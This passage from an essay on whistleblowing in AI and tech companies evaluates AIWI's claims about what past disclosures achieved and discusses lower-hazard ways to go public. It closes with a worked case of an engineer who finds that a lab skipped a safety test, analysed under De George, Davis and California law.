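| California SB 53 | Yes, for covered employees | Yes, for covered employees | No | Only if catastrophic |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes, including Congress | No | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately |

### What public disclosure has achieved

De George's last condition depends on whether going public works. AIWI's *ai and tech whistleblowers stories* is the fullest collection of relevant cases, describing six named whistleblowers and sixteen anonymous cases from AI and technology companies. AIWI reports that all six named cases affected the company involved.

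AIWI has a stake in that conclusion. It helps insiders speak up, campaigns for stronger laws and advertises its services on the same page. It discloses that it invited the whistleblowers to review their case studies but did not contact the companies. It chose the 22 cases from more than 70, and it counts increased public scrutiny as an effect, so almost any well-known case would qualify as having one. Warnings that nobody noticed are unlikely to appear in the collection.

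Some of AIWI's causal claims are also too strong. It says that Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook significantly influenced the introduction of the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, but both laws were already under way when she went public in autumn 2021. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft of the Online Safety Act in May 2021. Haugen later testified to legislators in both places and may well have influenced the final texts.

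AIWI likewise links Lukasz Krupski's reports about Tesla to the recall of two million vehicles. The US road safety regulator had opened its own investigation of the company's driver-assistance system in August 2021, after a series of crashes, so his share of the credit is hard to judge. AIWI credits Daniel Kokotajlo with influencing SB 53 on its case page, but says in its newsletter that the direct link is unknown, which is the safer claim.

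The effect is clearer when a company changes what someone exposed soon after the exposure. OpenAI dropped its exit terms within days of the press reports. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found that the company's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures. He raised this internally, then wrote to a federal regulator and senators and made the matter public in March 2024. Within days, Microsoft began blocking some of the prompts, though it kept the product on sale. AIWI says that Jones still works there.

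Jack Poulson resigned from Google in 2018 over Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that the company later abandoned. The Intercept had already exposed the project, and about 1,400 employees had signed a letter of protest. The case is good evidence that public pressure can work, but it is hard to tell from it how much one resignation adds.

Most of the recent cases are anonymous. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, 16 of the 30 anonymous cases it tracked in the year to February 2026 concerned AI safety, more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. This suggests that insiders now often prefer talking to a journalist anonymously to making a public statement under their own name. But AIWI chose which cases to include in both groups, and the sources were not always lab employees. One story relied on a former Pentagon contracting official, and another largely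 on people who knew how the government was using a chatbot. A third was about delays in building data centres, which does not seem to be a safety concern.

The strongest case of anonymous disclosure concerned Meta. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. The story was far more powerful with a document Meta could not deny than it would have been with only an unnamed source's opinion, and publishing the rule did not teach anyone to do harm.

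AIWI's evidence for other results is weaker. It notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after former employees described the company's lax safety practices to The Washington Post. But the French investigation of Elon Musk's companies had begun the year before, so the story can't have started it.

Public warnings also give campaigners something to cite. In September 2026 a coalition wrote to the US Senate asking for binding federal safety standards, and said that the summer's incidents with AI agents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" called for a strong response (ARI, 2026). We can't tell from the letter how much the warnings added to the effect of the incidents.

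### Going public with less hazard

An insider who decides to go public can still control how much danger the disclosure creates.

The most useful step is to report the broken promise without the technical details. This is easy when the lab has published a framework, because the insider can quote it and then say what happened. The insider can also say what they don't know and which document would prove them wrong. The technical details can go in confidence to the Attorney General, who has the authority to check the claim. If even reporting the broken promise would help an attacker, the insider should wait until the lab has fixed the problem, unless waiting is more dangerous.

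Sometimes an insider can direct attention to evidence that is already public. In 2025 a research group reported that a model released by the Chinese company Huawei was suspiciously similar to one from Alibaba. A person claiming to work at Huawei then alleged in an anonymous post, summarised by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, that colleagues had copied rivals' models. Anyone with the skills could compare the released models without trusting the post. But the comparison could not confirm the post's claims about who had done the copying, and Huawei said it had only followed common practice in using open-source code.

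An employee would also be wise to take legal advice before writing anything for the public. In California, a lawyer might suggest reporting to the Attorney General first, since the law protects such a report but not a public statement. The report would not make a later statement safe, but the employee would have a legal claim if the company punished them for the report.

Insiders can also go public as a group. The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, is the largest example from the frontier labs. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. The signatories came from competing companies, so no lab could dismiss the letter as one person's grievance.

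The letter posed little hazard because it asked for a policy and revealed no model, test or method. Readers could judge the proposal without secret evidence, and the signatures were evidence of what people in the industry thought. A smaller share of signatories stayed anonymous than in the 2024 letter on the right to warn. Support from managers may have made it safer to sign, but the letters asked for different things, so the comparison is rough.

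A letter that more than a thousand people at rival companies will sign has to leave out facts that only five of them know. Its signatories could say that the industry needed a way to slow down, but not that a particular lab had skipped a particular test last month. The five who knew about the test could instead write a short joint report to a regulator, which would spread the risk among them and show that they agree.

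### The engineer with the skipped test

Suppose the engineer works in California and has told nobody yet. Going public now would be wrong under De George's conditions, because a manager might quickly produce the missing record. The engineer also isn't yet justified, under Davis's conditions, in believing that the lab is doing anything seriously wrong, because an oversight would explain the evidence equally well. The first step is therefore to ask the manager about the record and suggest suspending the model's access to the company's systems until somebody finds it or runs the test.

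Suppose the manager confirms that nobody ran the test, refuses to suspend the model, and tells the engineer to drop the matter. The hotline and the safety committee don't help either. De George would now permit a public statement if the engineer had good reason to expect serious harm. He would probably not require one, because the log proves that nobody ran the test but not that the model is dangerous. His condition that going public be likely to succeed is easier to meet, since the test takes little work and a public statement might force the lab to run it within the day.

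On Davis's account, an engineer who builds software with the model may now have a duty to disclose, because the lab knows that it is breaking a safety promise and the engineer is helping it do so. Whether the wrong is serious enough depends on how much the model can do inside the company's systems. The engineer could fulfil the duty by telling the Attorney General, who is a suitable representative of the public, instead of a newspaper.

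The law supports the same choice. The lab promised in its framework to run the test before internal use, so the engineer has reasonable cause to believe that the lab has violated SB 53. Section 1102.5 then protects a report to the Attorney General even if the engineer's job has nothing to do with safety. The engineer should describe the test's design only if the office needs it, and should send that description through a lawyer. If the engineer tells a journalist instead, none of these protections applies.

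In the remaining case, the Attorney General's office does nothing for months while the lab gives the model more and more access. An engineer in Britain could then reasonably argue for legal protection, as could one in the EU if the lab's conduct breached the AI Act. In California, the ethical case for going public would be nearly as strong, but the engineer would have no legal protection.
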